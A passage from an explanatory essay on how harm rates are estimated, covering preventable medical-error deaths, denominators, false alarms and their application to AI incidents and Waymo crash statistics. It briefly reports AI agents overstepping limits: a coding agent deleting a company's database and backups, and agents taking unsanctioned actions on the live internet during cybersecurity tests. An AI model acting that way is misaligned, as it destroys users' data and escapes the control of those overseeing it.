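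In his 2001 article, Leape objected to the study's ethics, sample and method. He called it indefensible to treat an error as less important because the patient was going to die soon. The sample consisted of elderly veterans from hospitals that had chosen to take part, so it could not represent the country. The estimate of three-month survival depended on only seven patients, six percent of the 111. He wrote that only 62 patients had more than one review, although his own breakdown of the reviews adds up to 121 patients instead of 111. Two Harvard statisticians told him that the adjustments had lowered the result. He also suspected the reviewers of bias, because by 2001 many doctors resented the Institute's figures and wanted them to be wrong.

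His objections to the sample apply equally to the 6 percent figure, which he welcomed. He thought it fell in the middle of the Institute's range and that the headlines should have reported that it confirmed the high estimate. As a share of all hospital deaths, 6 percent falls near the bottom of that range.

The ethical dispute was narrower than it first appeared. In Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001), Hayward said that a patient's short life expectancy doesn't make errors unimportant. He and Hofer had begun their work before the Institute's report came out, and most of the problems they found involved difficult decisions about very sick patients, not blunders. But life expectancy does affect how to interpret the total. The Institute had compared its figure with the 43,458 people who died in motor vehicle accidents, many of whom could have expected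 to live for decades. Readers can't judge that comparison without knowing how much longer the hospital patients would have lived.

Leape concluded that the argument over numbers was a distraction: "We do not make hospitals safer by counting bodies." He argued that investigators study an accident to prevent the next one, and that an error has the same cause whether the patient had three hours or three years to live. He was right that a hospital cannot learn what to fix from a death toll. But the toll had other uses, and a year earlier Leape himself had credited the shocking figures with part of the report's impact.

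### A quarter of a million deaths

Later estimates were much higher. In 2013, John James took a weighted average of four studies that used the Global Trigger Tool and estimated at least 210,000 preventable deaths a year, as Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reported. He roughly doubled the figure to 400,000 to allow for errors the tool misses, such as undocumented mistakes and missed diagnoses. The Health Care Blog objected that no statistical model supported the doubling.

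In 2016, Martin Makary and Michael Daniel published an article in the *BMJ* that put the toll at 251,454 deaths a year and called medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States. The article contained no new data. Shojania and Dixon-Woods, two specialists in patient safety, explained in *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (2016) that Makary and Daniel had averaged four earlier estimates.

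| Source | What it covered | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Federal inspector general | 838 hospital stays by Medicare patients, October 2008 | 12 |
| Landrigan and colleagues | 2,341 admissions in North Carolina, 2002 to 2007 | 14 |
| Classen and colleagues | 795 admissions at three hospitals, 2004 | 9 |
| HealthGrades, a company that sells hospital ratings | Billing codes, combined with assumed death rates for each complication | 389,576 (national estimate) |

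The first three sources contain 35 deaths in total. When Classen's sample is scaled to 33.6 million admissions, each death in it represents about 42,000. Its nine deaths give a national total of 380,000, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 170,000 to 720,000. Classen and colleagues had not asked whether any of the nine was preventable. Skeptical Scalpel objected that Makary counted them all. Makary wrote in the article that some people consider every death caused by medical care preventable.

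Shojania and Dixon-Woods also revived McDonald and colleagues' objection. The first three studies set out to count injuries and had no stated method for deciding whether an injury caused a later death. Suppose an infection is causing an intensive care patient's organs to fail, and he gets a rash from an antibiotic he is known to be allergic to. The rash is a preventable adverse event. If his organs keep failing after his doctors change the antibiotic and he dies a week later, the rash probably did not kill him, but his death could still be included in the total.

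The HealthGrades estimate has a related weakness, because complications are most common among patients who were already likely to die. In one study that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite, patients who caught a *C. difficile* bowel infection in the hospital had a baseline risk of death of 8.0 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for other patients. Blaming the infection for the whole difference in mortality would overstate its effect. HealthGrades attributed more than half of all hospital deaths to preventable causes.

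Makary and Daniel also applied the samples to a population that differed from them. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and the trigger-tool studies left out some low-risk admissions. But the national total covers all hospital stays, and the most common kind, at about 10 percent, is the birth of a healthy baby.

Perhaps the simplest check is to compare the estimate with the total number of hospital deaths. Respectful Insolence's *Do medical errors really kill a quarter of a million people* (2016) pointed out that 251,454 deaths would be about 35 percent of that total. When doctors have reviewed hospital deaths and judged whether better care would have prevented them, they have usually put the share at 1 to 3 percent. The largest such study that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite found 3.6 percent, which would mean about 25,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, a tenth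 of the Makary figure.

Defenders of the high estimates often reply that these estimates leave out missed diagnoses and other errors. Shojania and Dixon-Woods accept that such errors kill people, but warn against adding up the deaths from each kind, because a patient who suffered a missed diagnosis, a drug error and an infection before dying could be counted three times.

A 2020 study again pointed to a toll far below 250,000, according to Respectful Insolence's *Is medical error really the third most common cause of death* (2020). Pooling studies does not settle the number, because researchers define preventable deaths differently. In a later review of such studies, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found that 13 of 23 counted a death as preventable if it scored at least four on a six-point scale, while the others used different rules. Using death certificates would avoid sampling, but their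 cause-of-death codes cover human and organizational failures poorly, as *Medical adverse events in the US 2018 mortality data* explains. Certificates work better for errors with their own code, such as medication errors. One study found 7,391 deaths from medication errors on American certificates for 1993.

This evidence best supports an estimate that preventable errors kill tens of thousands of American hospital patients a year. The direct reviews of deaths suggest a number in the lower part of that range. The evidence does not support the figure of 250,000.

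### How imperfect review inflates a rare event

Even the estimates from direct reviews may be too high because of the false alarms described earlier. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 deaths are preventable, and that reviewers recognize 80 percent of these, miss the rest, and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other deaths.

| | Deaths | Flagged as preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable | 100 | 80 |
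| Not preventable | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 |

The reviewers report that 5.75 percent of deaths were preventable, almost six times the true share. Only 80 of the 575 deaths they flagged, or 14 percent, were preventable. They missed 20 preventable deaths but wrongly flagged 495 others, because there were 99 times as many non-preventable deaths as preventable ones.

The same reviewers would be accurate if 20 percent of the deaths were preventable and would undercount if the share were higher. For example, they would report 27.5 percent if the true share were 30 percent. A method that works well for common injuries can therefore be badly wrong for preventable deaths, even if the reviewers are just as careful.

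If the error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true share:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (5.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 1 percent. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the assumed rate is 4 percent instead of 5, the result is 2.3 percent, and if it is 6 percent, the result is negative. Nobody can measure the rate directly, because nobody has a set of real deaths whose preventability is known for certain. If Hayward and Hofer's reviewers had wrongly flagged 6 percent of deaths, they would have reported the same 6 percent even if none of the deaths had been preventable.

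Requiring two reviewers to agree helps a lot if their mistakes are independent. In the example, they would both flag 64 of the preventable deaths and about 25 of the others, and report 0.9 percent. But hindsight bias leads them to make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

In *Overestimating Outcome Rates*, Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) used computer simulations and a review of studies of preventable hospital deaths to show how ignoring measurement error can badly distort an estimated rate. Their concern applies to claims of about 100,000 preventable deaths a year, because such claims depend on counting the cases that reviewers rate above some cutoff.

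Random disagreement spreads the ratings out and pushes many ordinary cases over the cutoff. Suppose the true preventability of deaths follows a bell curve and 1 percent lie above the cutoff. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, about what the British and American death reviews achieved, 12 percent of the ratings will lie above the cutoff. Averaging four independent reviews of each death lowers this to about 4 percent. Actual ratings do not follow a bell curve because most are at or near zero, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

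### A headline total for harm by AI agents

Estimating how many serious accidents AI agents cause in a year would require a similar chain of multiplications. In the hypothetical audit described earlier, about 3 sessions per 1,000 involved harm. If agents worldwide run a billion sessions a year, 5 percent of the harmful ones are serious, and better design would have prevented half of those, the total is about 75,000 serious, preventable accidents. With the same audit but guesses of 10 percent serious and 70 percent preventable, the total is about 210,000.

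| Number needed | Possible source | How firm it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in a year | Each company's own records | A count inside one company, an estimate for the whole industry |
| Share with harm | An audit of flagged and unflagged sessions | A measurement with a wide margin of error |
| Share of harm that is serious | Follow-up with the people affected | Mostly a guess without follow-up, because many losses appear outside the log |
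| Share that was preventable | Reruns with and without a safeguard, or expert judgment | A measurement for cases that investigators can rerun, otherwise an opinion |
| Share that would have happened without the agent | The same tasks done by people or by simpler software | A guess until somebody makes the comparison |

The last row is McDonald and colleagues' objection applied to agents. People also delete the wrong folder, so some of the losses in an audit would have occurred even if an employee had done the work. A company could measure this better than a hospital can, by randomly assigning similar tasks to agents and employees and comparing the losses.

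Scaling up from one company to all companies would be another guess. Coding agents allowed to delete files probably cause more damage per session than agents that only search the web. Applying the coding agents' rate to every session would repeat the mistake of applying elderly patients' risks to births.

False alarms could distort an AI total even more than a medical one, because harm in ordinary sessions is likely to be much rarer than 1 in 100. If harm occurs in 1 session in 10,000 and a language model wrongly reports it in 1 in 1,000, the count will be about 11 times too high even if the model catches every real case. *Inference for Error-Prone Count Data* (2025) describes one of the statistical methods for correcting such counts and applies it to tests of reading aloud that both people and an AI system had scored.

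The correction needs a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. Auditors of agents have an advantage over doctors here because they can build test sessions in which they know whether harm occurred, then see how often the reviewer is wrong. By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless test sessions with no false alarms. The test sessions would also have to resemble real ones.

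A company or agency that publishes a total anyway could list each multiplier beside it, with its source and margin of error. Other researchers could then replace a guessed multiplier when somebody measures the real value, which nobody could do for the estimate of 44,000 deaths.

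## Rates of harm per unit of exposure

The number of deaths from medication errors on American death certificates more than doubled between 1983 and 1993, according to the Institute of Medicine. Among outpatients, it rose more than eightfold. The count alone can't show whether doctors and pharmacists became much more careless, prescribed more drugs, treated more people outside hospitals or recorded causes of death differently.

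To find out whether an activity is dangerous, or becoming more so, researchers divide the number of harms by exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) applies this to AI. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or companies may be using twice as much AI. Dividing by exposure accounts only for the change in use, and the rate is still wrong if the count of harms is incomplete.

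### Denominators in medicine

The Harvard researchers and their successors divided injuries by hospital admissions. Other studies divide by days in hospital, operations or drugs, and each choice suits a different question.

| Denominator | Question it suits | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | How likely is a hospital stay to injure a patient? | How long patients stay |
| Patient-day | How risky is a day on this ward? | How much treatment patients get in a day |
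| Catheter-day (one patient with a catheter for one day) | How well do staff insert and look after catheters? | Catheters that patients did not need |
| Procedure | How risky is this operation? | How sick the patients were, and whether they needed the operation |
| Medication order | How often do doctors prescribe wrongly? | Mistakes made after the doctor writes the order |
| Dose | How often does a patient get the wrong drug or amount? | Whether many wrong doses came from one wrong order |

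The same injuries can produce very different rates depending on how they are counted. *The Critical Care Safety Study* used direct observation in two intensive care units and found 120 adverse events among 391 patients, who had 420 admissions and spent 1,490 days there. One could report that 20 percent of patients had an adverse event, or that there were 29 events per 100 admissions or 81 per 1,000 patient-days. All three are correct, but comparing the last figure with another hospital's rate per admission would badly mislead a reader about both.

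Rates per admission depend on how long patients stay. In the teaching-hospital study that reported adverse events in 45.8 percent of patients, the likelihood of an event rose by about 6 percent with each day in hospital. A hospital that starts sending patients home earlier will therefore report fewer injuries per admission, even if each day is as dangerous as before. Dividing by patient-days corrects for this but creates a smaller distortion, because an injured patient often stays longer and the extra days add to the denominator.

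A narrow denominator can make care look worse when it has improved. Suppose patients on a ward spend a total of 1,000 days a month with a catheter in a large vein, and five of them get infections. The staff then stop using catheters in the patients who need them least, which reduces catheter-days to 500 and infections to three. The rate rises from 5 to 6 per 1,000 catheter-days, although two fewer patients get infected.

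Measuring errors against a small unit of exposure, such as a single dose, can also make a common problem sound rare. The Institute of Medicine estimated that American hospitals gave patients 3.75 billion doses of drugs a year, or roughly 110 per admission. One error per 1,000 doses would mean about one error for every nine admissions.

### Drug errors in intensive care

*Preventable adverse drug events in hospitalized patients* compared intensive care units with general wards, using 4,031 adult admissions to 11 units at two hospitals. It counted preventable injuries from drugs together with near misses. Intensive care units had 19 of these events per 1,000 patient-days, and general wards had about 10.

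But intensive care patients also receive more drugs. When the researchers adjusted for the number of drugs each patient received, the difference disappeared. For each prescribed drug, there were 1.27 events per 1,000 patient-days in intensive care and 1.07 elsewhere. Dividing the unadjusted rates by these figures implies about 15 drugs per patient in intensive care and 9 elsewhere. In interviews, the researchers also found almost no differences in how teams and systems worked in the two kinds of unit.

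A patient who wants to know the risk of a day in intensive care needs the unadjusted rate, because the extra drugs are part of that risk. To find out whether the staff handle drugs less safely, a manager needs the rate adjusted for the number of drugs. But this adjusted rate could stay the same even if doctors prescribed five unnecessary drugs to every patient and more patients were injured as a result. It also counts every event equally, although the drug injuries in intensive care were more severe.

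Adjustment did not, however, explain why medical intensive care units had 25 events per 1,000 patient-days and surgical ones had 14. The two kinds of unit prescribed similar numbers of drugs, and their patients were about equally sick.

### Totals in the incident databases

The public databases of AI incidents have no denominator. The AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit cases, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The database added another 148 between May and July 2026, which brought its numbering to 1618, and the numbering has since reached at least 1803.

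The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to collect AI incidents and hazards from the news. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 of them in early December 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm, and the software applies the term broadly. One December entry is Elon Musk's warning that AI might cause human extinction, and another is the Greek prime minister's warning to students about faked videos.

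A rise in these totals could mean that AI is causing more harm per use. It could also mean that more people are using AI, that journalists are writing about it more, or that the people who maintain a database are working harder. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), an editor's account of new cases in the AI Incident Database, includes an example of this extra work. Reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search back through local news, which added a cluster of Kosovo incidents to the database. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often harm occurs.

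The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. That share corrects for the amount of news coverage, but it does not measure exposure. More articles about new models would lower it even if AI systems were injuring as many people as before.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show how unstable incident counts are. They searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but a few of the later entries described harm to large groups. Counting the people those entries might cover gave a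 2025 total of between 10,014 and 110,025.

Driverless cars provide a rare chance to compare press reports with a fuller record. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage once a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the state had as many as 22 collisions. The paper also used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in only 15.3 percent of months (kappa 0.06, barely better than chance).

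Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of incidents in the database by miles driven. The number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, so they attributed the volume of incidents to growth in driving rather than to increasing danger. This is plausible, but the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

Medical reporting systems have the same limitation. In Australia, 324 general practitioners voluntarily reported 805 incidents over about 20 months in the 1990s. The Institute of Medicine considered such reports useful for learning what kinds of errors occur, but not how often, because nobody knew how many patients could have been affected.

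### Choosing a denominator for AI agents

A company that runs agents can count its own activity, but it has to choose a unit. Santoro describes a similar choice for AI in hospitals. Dividing harm by the number of model outputs would include hundreds of background calculations in one hospital stay that no doctor sees. If the unit were patient visits that involved AI, a trivial use would count the same as one in which AI determined the diagnosis. Santoro suggests an intermediate unit, decisions in which AI made a recommendation and a clinician responded, but most hospital records do not identify these decisions.

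For agents, the main candidates for the unit of exposure are the task, the session, the tool call, the hour of operation and the irreversible action, such as deleting a file that has no backup or sending a payment. Suppose a company replaces its coding agent with a new version. The old version caused 100 harmful events in a month and the new one causes 160, all through irreversible actions. The new version finishes each task in one session, whereas users often had to restart the old one. It also works faster, makes more tool calls and takes more irreversible actions.

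| Unit of exposure | Amount, old version | Amount, new version | Harm rate, old version | Harm rate, new version | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.0 per 1,000 | 1.6 per 1,000 | Up 60% |
| Session | 250,000 | 100,000 | 0.4 per 1,000 | 1.6 per 1,000 | Up 300% |
| Tool call | 10 million | 20 million | 10 per million | 8 per million | Down 20% |
| Hour of operation | 50,000 | 40,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 4 per 1,000 | Up 100% |
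| Irreversible action | 20,000 | 80,000 | 5 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | Down 60% |

Both the company's claim that harm had fallen by 60 percent and a critic's claim that it had quadrupled could be true. The rate per task is the best basis for an overall comparison, because users want the task done and do not care how many steps it takes. But the comparison works only if the tasks are similar, and users may give a more capable agent harder and riskier work.

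The rate per irreversible action helps to explain the change. Harm per task is the number of irreversible actions per task multiplied by the harm per irreversible action:

old version: 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, or 1.0 per 1,000 tasks

new version: 0.8 × 0.002 = 0.0016, or 1.6 per 1,000 tasks

Each irreversible action has become safer, but the agent takes four times as many of them. Similarly, patients in intensive care had more drug events because they received more drugs. The company could reduce the harm by limiting what the agent may delete or send without permission, an option it would miss if it looked only at the rate per irreversible action.

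Tool calls are easy to count but make a poor denominator, because most of them are harmless. An agent that started reading every file twice would lower its harm rate per call without becoming any safer. Hours are also a poor denominator, because an agent can do serious harm in seconds. According to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a company that handles bookings for car rental firms, in nine seconds with a single request to another program.

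Irreversible actions are the hardest to count, because the log may not show whether an action can be undone. The loss of the PocketOS database was much more serious because the same request also removed the backups. A company would need to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible, and apply the same list to every version of the agent.

Mengesha and colleagues propose making such choices explicit with a template that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to that risk, what event counts as harm, and the period covered. For a coding agent, one might measure how many of the sessions in which the agent had permission to delete customer data ended in a permanent loss of data each month. This measure excludes sessions without that permission, just as a rate per catheter-day excludes patients without catheters.

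The template works less well for deliberate misuse. Criminals do not disclose how often they try to use AI for fraud or hacking, and failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine a trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### Driverless cars per million miles

Santoro says driverless cars are the one field of AI that largely avoids the denominator problem, because regulators can count both crashes and miles. However, federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an account by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of its own research. Only Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as a Google project, voluntarily publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver. The IIHS researchers identified 50 sufficiently serious crashes involving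 Cruise, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove with nobody behind the wheel, up to the end of January 2025. Its human benchmark is the number of police-reported crashes divided by the miles people drove, with vehicle types, road types and locations matched to Waymo's. The data on Waymo's crashes came from federal reports, and the company supplied its mileage. The paper found that Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with a reported injury and crashes with an airbag deployment than the human benchmark.

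According to Human Progress, a website that summarized the paper, Waymo cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark. They had 92 percent fewer crashes involving pedestrians and 82 percent fewer involving cyclists.

IIHS later made its own comparison, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. The reports were hard to compare because companies had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on a parking-lot entrance, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. The researchers removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of these to the police. They counted a crash with an airbag deployment, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left.

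Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles, which was 68 percent below the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 75 percent, allowing for chance alone.

Deciding which crashes to count is probably a larger source of uncertainty. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026), a transportation news site, suggested that the San Francisco figure might reflect inconsistent police reporting rather than worse driving. The overall figure also depends on where Waymo drives. If Waymo moved more cars to San Francisco, the overall reduction could shrink even if it drove just as safely in every city.

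Another objection, made by Streetsblog USA, is that the human average is far too low a standard. That average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is a reasonable benchmark for whether replacing ordinary drivers would reduce crashes, but it does not show whether Waymo's cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person, or whether the company has prevented all the crashes it reasonably could.

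The trade newsletter EVwire adds that Waymo's own figures compare its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, and depend on a model of how many human crashes go unreported. The figures therefore don't show how the two compare on freeways.

The most serious crashes are the rarest, so there is the least data on them. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury than its benchmark predicts, a 95 percent reduction. This implies that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and Waymo's cars had three. The 95 percent confidence interval around a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from 85 to 99 percent, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

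### Rates that developers publish

For chatbots, only the developers can measure exposure directly. According to Mengesha and colleagues, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users that December, so the same share would be about 1.3 million people a week.

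This rate measures risky use, not harm. Many of these people may have been suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have received useful help. The share of users would probably be higher over a month, because different people go through a crisis in different weeks. Google had not published a comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026.

Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's figure with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots. They also used OpenAI's test results on how often each version of its model gave an undesired response to a conversation about self-harm.

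| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | Tripled |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up about 1.7 times |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

If the number of bad chatbot responses rises while the rate per conversation falls, each conversation has probably become safer, though someone who saw only the count would think chatbots had become more dangerous. The total still matters because a regulator that looked only at the falling rate could miss that more people were being exposed to bad responses.

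The estimates are weaker than they look in the table. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 0.15 percent of users were at risk throughout both years and on every company's chatbot, so the estimated growth in exposure reflects only growth in the number of users. The falling rate comes entirely from OpenAI's own tests, which used conversations chosen to be challenging. The model may have done much better in ordinary conversations, so the millions of undesired responses could be a large overestimate. Mengesha and colleagues gave a probability of 58.6 percent to their conclusion that harm per conversation fell while exposure grew.

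OpenAI's figure also concerns conversations, in which the user decides what to do with the answer, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents delete files or misdirect payments. To publish an equivalent rate for agents, a company would have to audit a sample of their sessions.

### Ten unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs

Until such audits exist, most figures for agents will come from tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. According to the AI Incident Database's entry on the episode, Anthropic and OpenAI agents acted on the live internet during cybersecurity evaluations.

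Ten out of 122 is 8.2 percent. The Wilson formula, which works better than the simplest method when there are few events, gives the 95 percent interval for a rate *p* found in *n* trials:

(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is 0.082, *n* is 122 and *z* is 1.96, the standard value for 95 percent confidence. The result is 9.5 percent plus or minus 5.0, or about 4.5 to 14 percent. So even within this test, the true rate could be lower than the measured 8.2 percent by nearly half, or higher by three-quarters.

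The 8.2 percent rate comes from cybersecurity tests and is not a good estimate for ordinary use, where it would predict 82,000 unsanctioned actions a day for a company with a million daily sessions. The tests give agents hacking tasks and tools that few users would give them, and evaluators choose situations in which they suspect something could go wrong. An unsanctioned action is also not necessarily harmful. Ordinary work, however, exposes agents to hazards that the tests leave out, such as destroying a customer's only copy of a file, so the test rate is not an upper limit either.

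### When nothing goes wrong

A test may also produce no unsanctioned actions at all. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time is the one for which:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small rates, the solution is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three used earlier. If none of the 122 runs had included an unsanctioned action, the true rate could still have been as high as 2.5 percent.

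The rule also shows how long it takes to demonstrate that a type of disaster is rare. To show that driverless cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. This would take about 75 weeks at the 4 million miles a week that EVwire reports for Waymo's fleet. A single fatal crash would increase the number of miles needed.

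Both calculations assume independent trials, but repeated runs of one model are not independent. Ten unsanctioned actions might come from ten different weaknesses or from one weakness repeated ten times.

Statisticians adjust for this by estimating how many independent trials the data are worth:

effective number of trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per task and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always end the same way. Suppose the 122 runs consisted of about ten attempts at each of twelve tasks, with a correlation of 0.3. They would then provide only as much information as about 33 independent runs. The interval around 8.2 percent would widen from 4.5–14 percent to about 3–22 percent, and a clean result would rule out only rates above 9 percent. With a correlation of 1, the 122 runs would provide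 only as much information as about 12 independent runs.

Repeating the same tasks would help little. An evaluator would learn more from new tasks, and should publish the number of tasks as well as the number of runs. A company that measures harm in real use should likewise calculate its margin of error from the variation between customers and between weeks, not from the number of sessions alone.

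## Harm from what was not done

Reviewers most easily overlook harm from errors of omission, in which clinicians fail to do something they should have done, and the measured rate of harm is then too low. Suppose a patient goes to a clinic with a sudden, severe headache, and the doctor diagnoses migraine and sends her home. A week later she arrives at an emergency room in a coma. Doctors there promptly find a burst aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery of the brain, but she dies. Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023), who give this example in *Burden of Serious Harms from Diagnostic Error in the USA*, point out that a hospital autopsy would find no diagnostic error.

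The hospital's chart describes good care, and the clinic's chart describes a headache and a plausible diagnosis. The doctor who wrote the clinic's chart may never learn that the patient died. Her death also seems to have been caused by the disease, because burst aneurysms kill many people who get prompt treatment. An overdose of morphine, by contrast, leaves a record of the order, the dose and perhaps an antidote. Some review methods make omissions even less likely to be counted. The Global Trigger Tool, for example, leaves out most of them.

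The Harvard researchers counted omissions when they could see them in the chart. In their second paper, Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991) sorted the New York injuries by type. Reviewers blamed negligence for 17 percent of injuries from surgery, 75 percent of diagnostic mishaps, and 77 percent of failures in noninvasive treatment, which the paper labels "errors of omission".

Unlike a wound infection, which is an injury whether or not anyone is to blame, a missed diagnosis counts as an adverse event only if a reviewer decides that the doctor should have made it. That decision is already close to a finding of negligence. Reviewers probably recorded few of the diagnoses that a careful doctor could also have missed, so these percentages do not prove that doctors are more careless when they diagnose than when they operate.

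The 1999 report *To Err Is Human* mentioned diagnosis "only in passing", according to the 2023 editorial *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* by Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber. The best early figure for hospital deaths from diagnostic error was a rough guess of 40,000 to 80,000 a year. The National Academy of Medicine, as the Institute of Medicine is now called, did not devote a report to the subject until 2015. That report defined a diagnostic error as a failure to explain a patient's health problem accurately and in time, or to communicate that explanation to the patient.

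### The estimate of 795,000

Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that diagnostic errors kill 371,000 Americans a year and permanently disable another 424,000. Like the Institute of Medicine's death toll, the total of 795,000 comes from a chain of multiplications rather than a count of individual people, but this time the researchers published every step.

They started with 15 dangerous diseases in three groups: vascular events such as stroke, infections such as sepsis, and cancers. For each disease, they calculated:

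serious harms = cases per year × diagnostic error rate × serious harms per error

Hospital discharge data and cancer registries supplied the number of cases, and clinical studies supplied the error rates. Few studies had measured how often missing a particular disease led to death or disability. The researchers therefore used one average, 30.8 percent, for every disease and multiplied it by a severity weight, since missing a torn aorta is more dangerous than missing pneumonia. In the editorial's example, doctors miss a disease 10 percent of the time and its weight is 2, so 6.16 percent (10% × 30.8% × 2) of people with the disease suffer serious harm.

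The three groups together came to 603,000 serious harms. In clinical studies, they had accounted for 75.8 percent of all serious harm from misdiagnosis, so the researchers divided 603,000 by 0.758 to estimate a total of 795,000. The severity weights affect how harm is divided among diseases but not this total, which is 30.8 percent of an estimated 2.59 million diagnostic errors.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the 30.8 percent figure, which is 374 deaths or permanent disabilities among 1,216 errors in five studies. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues examined all five. Two were surveys that asked doctors to recall a diagnostic error, and doctors tend to remember the errors that caused serious harm. Two reviewed records selected by triggers, which also favors patients who came to harm. The fifth used voluntary incident reports, which probably missed serious cases, and it had the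 lowest harm rate.

The published range of 598,000 to 1,023,000 comes from ten million computer simulations that varied the inputs within their margins of error. The range does not account for the possibility that most of the five studies drew on unusually harmful errors. If the true harm rate were half as high, the total would be about 400,000, well below the range.

The total also depends on how hospitals code diseases. The main analysis counted a disease if it came first or second on a patient's list of diagnoses. Counting only the first lowers the estimate to 549,000. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues considered this figure closer to the truth, because a missed disease that killed or disabled someone would usually be listed first. They still thought the problem was large enough to require action.

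They also wanted researchers to compare patients who suffered a diagnostic error with similar patients who did not. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* makes a rough comparison. It treats an emergency department visit shortly before an admission for a condition such as stroke as a potential diagnostic error. The 30-day mortality was 15.6 percent for patients with such a visit and 14.8 percent for the others. The totals from Newman-Toker and colleagues imply that about 14 percent of diagnostic errors end in death.

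The two figures are not strictly comparable. Some of the earlier visits had nothing to do with the later illness, the patients whom doctors sent home may have been less sick, and the data omit anyone who died at home. All three problems make errors look less deadly than they are, but the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole difference between the figures.

Newman-Toker and colleagues checked their result against hospital studies, which suggest that 0.7 percent of the 35.4 million annual hospital stays involve a harmful diagnostic error and that 29.1 percent of those errors are fatal. These figures give 72,000 deaths a year, nearly three times the 25,000 preventable hospital deaths of all kinds that the largest direct review implied. A correct diagnosis would not always have prevented a death that followed a diagnostic error, which may explain much of the difference.

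By the same check, about 83 percent of the serious harm starts outside hospital wards, where there is the least direct evidence. To estimate the risk in primary care, the researchers extrapolated from cases in which doctors mistook a stroke for harmless dizziness, and they arbitrarily set the margin of error at plus or minus 50 percent. The estimate is a good reason to look beyond hospital charts, but the evidence is far less precise than the figure of 795,000 suggests.

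### Reviewing the diagnosis directly

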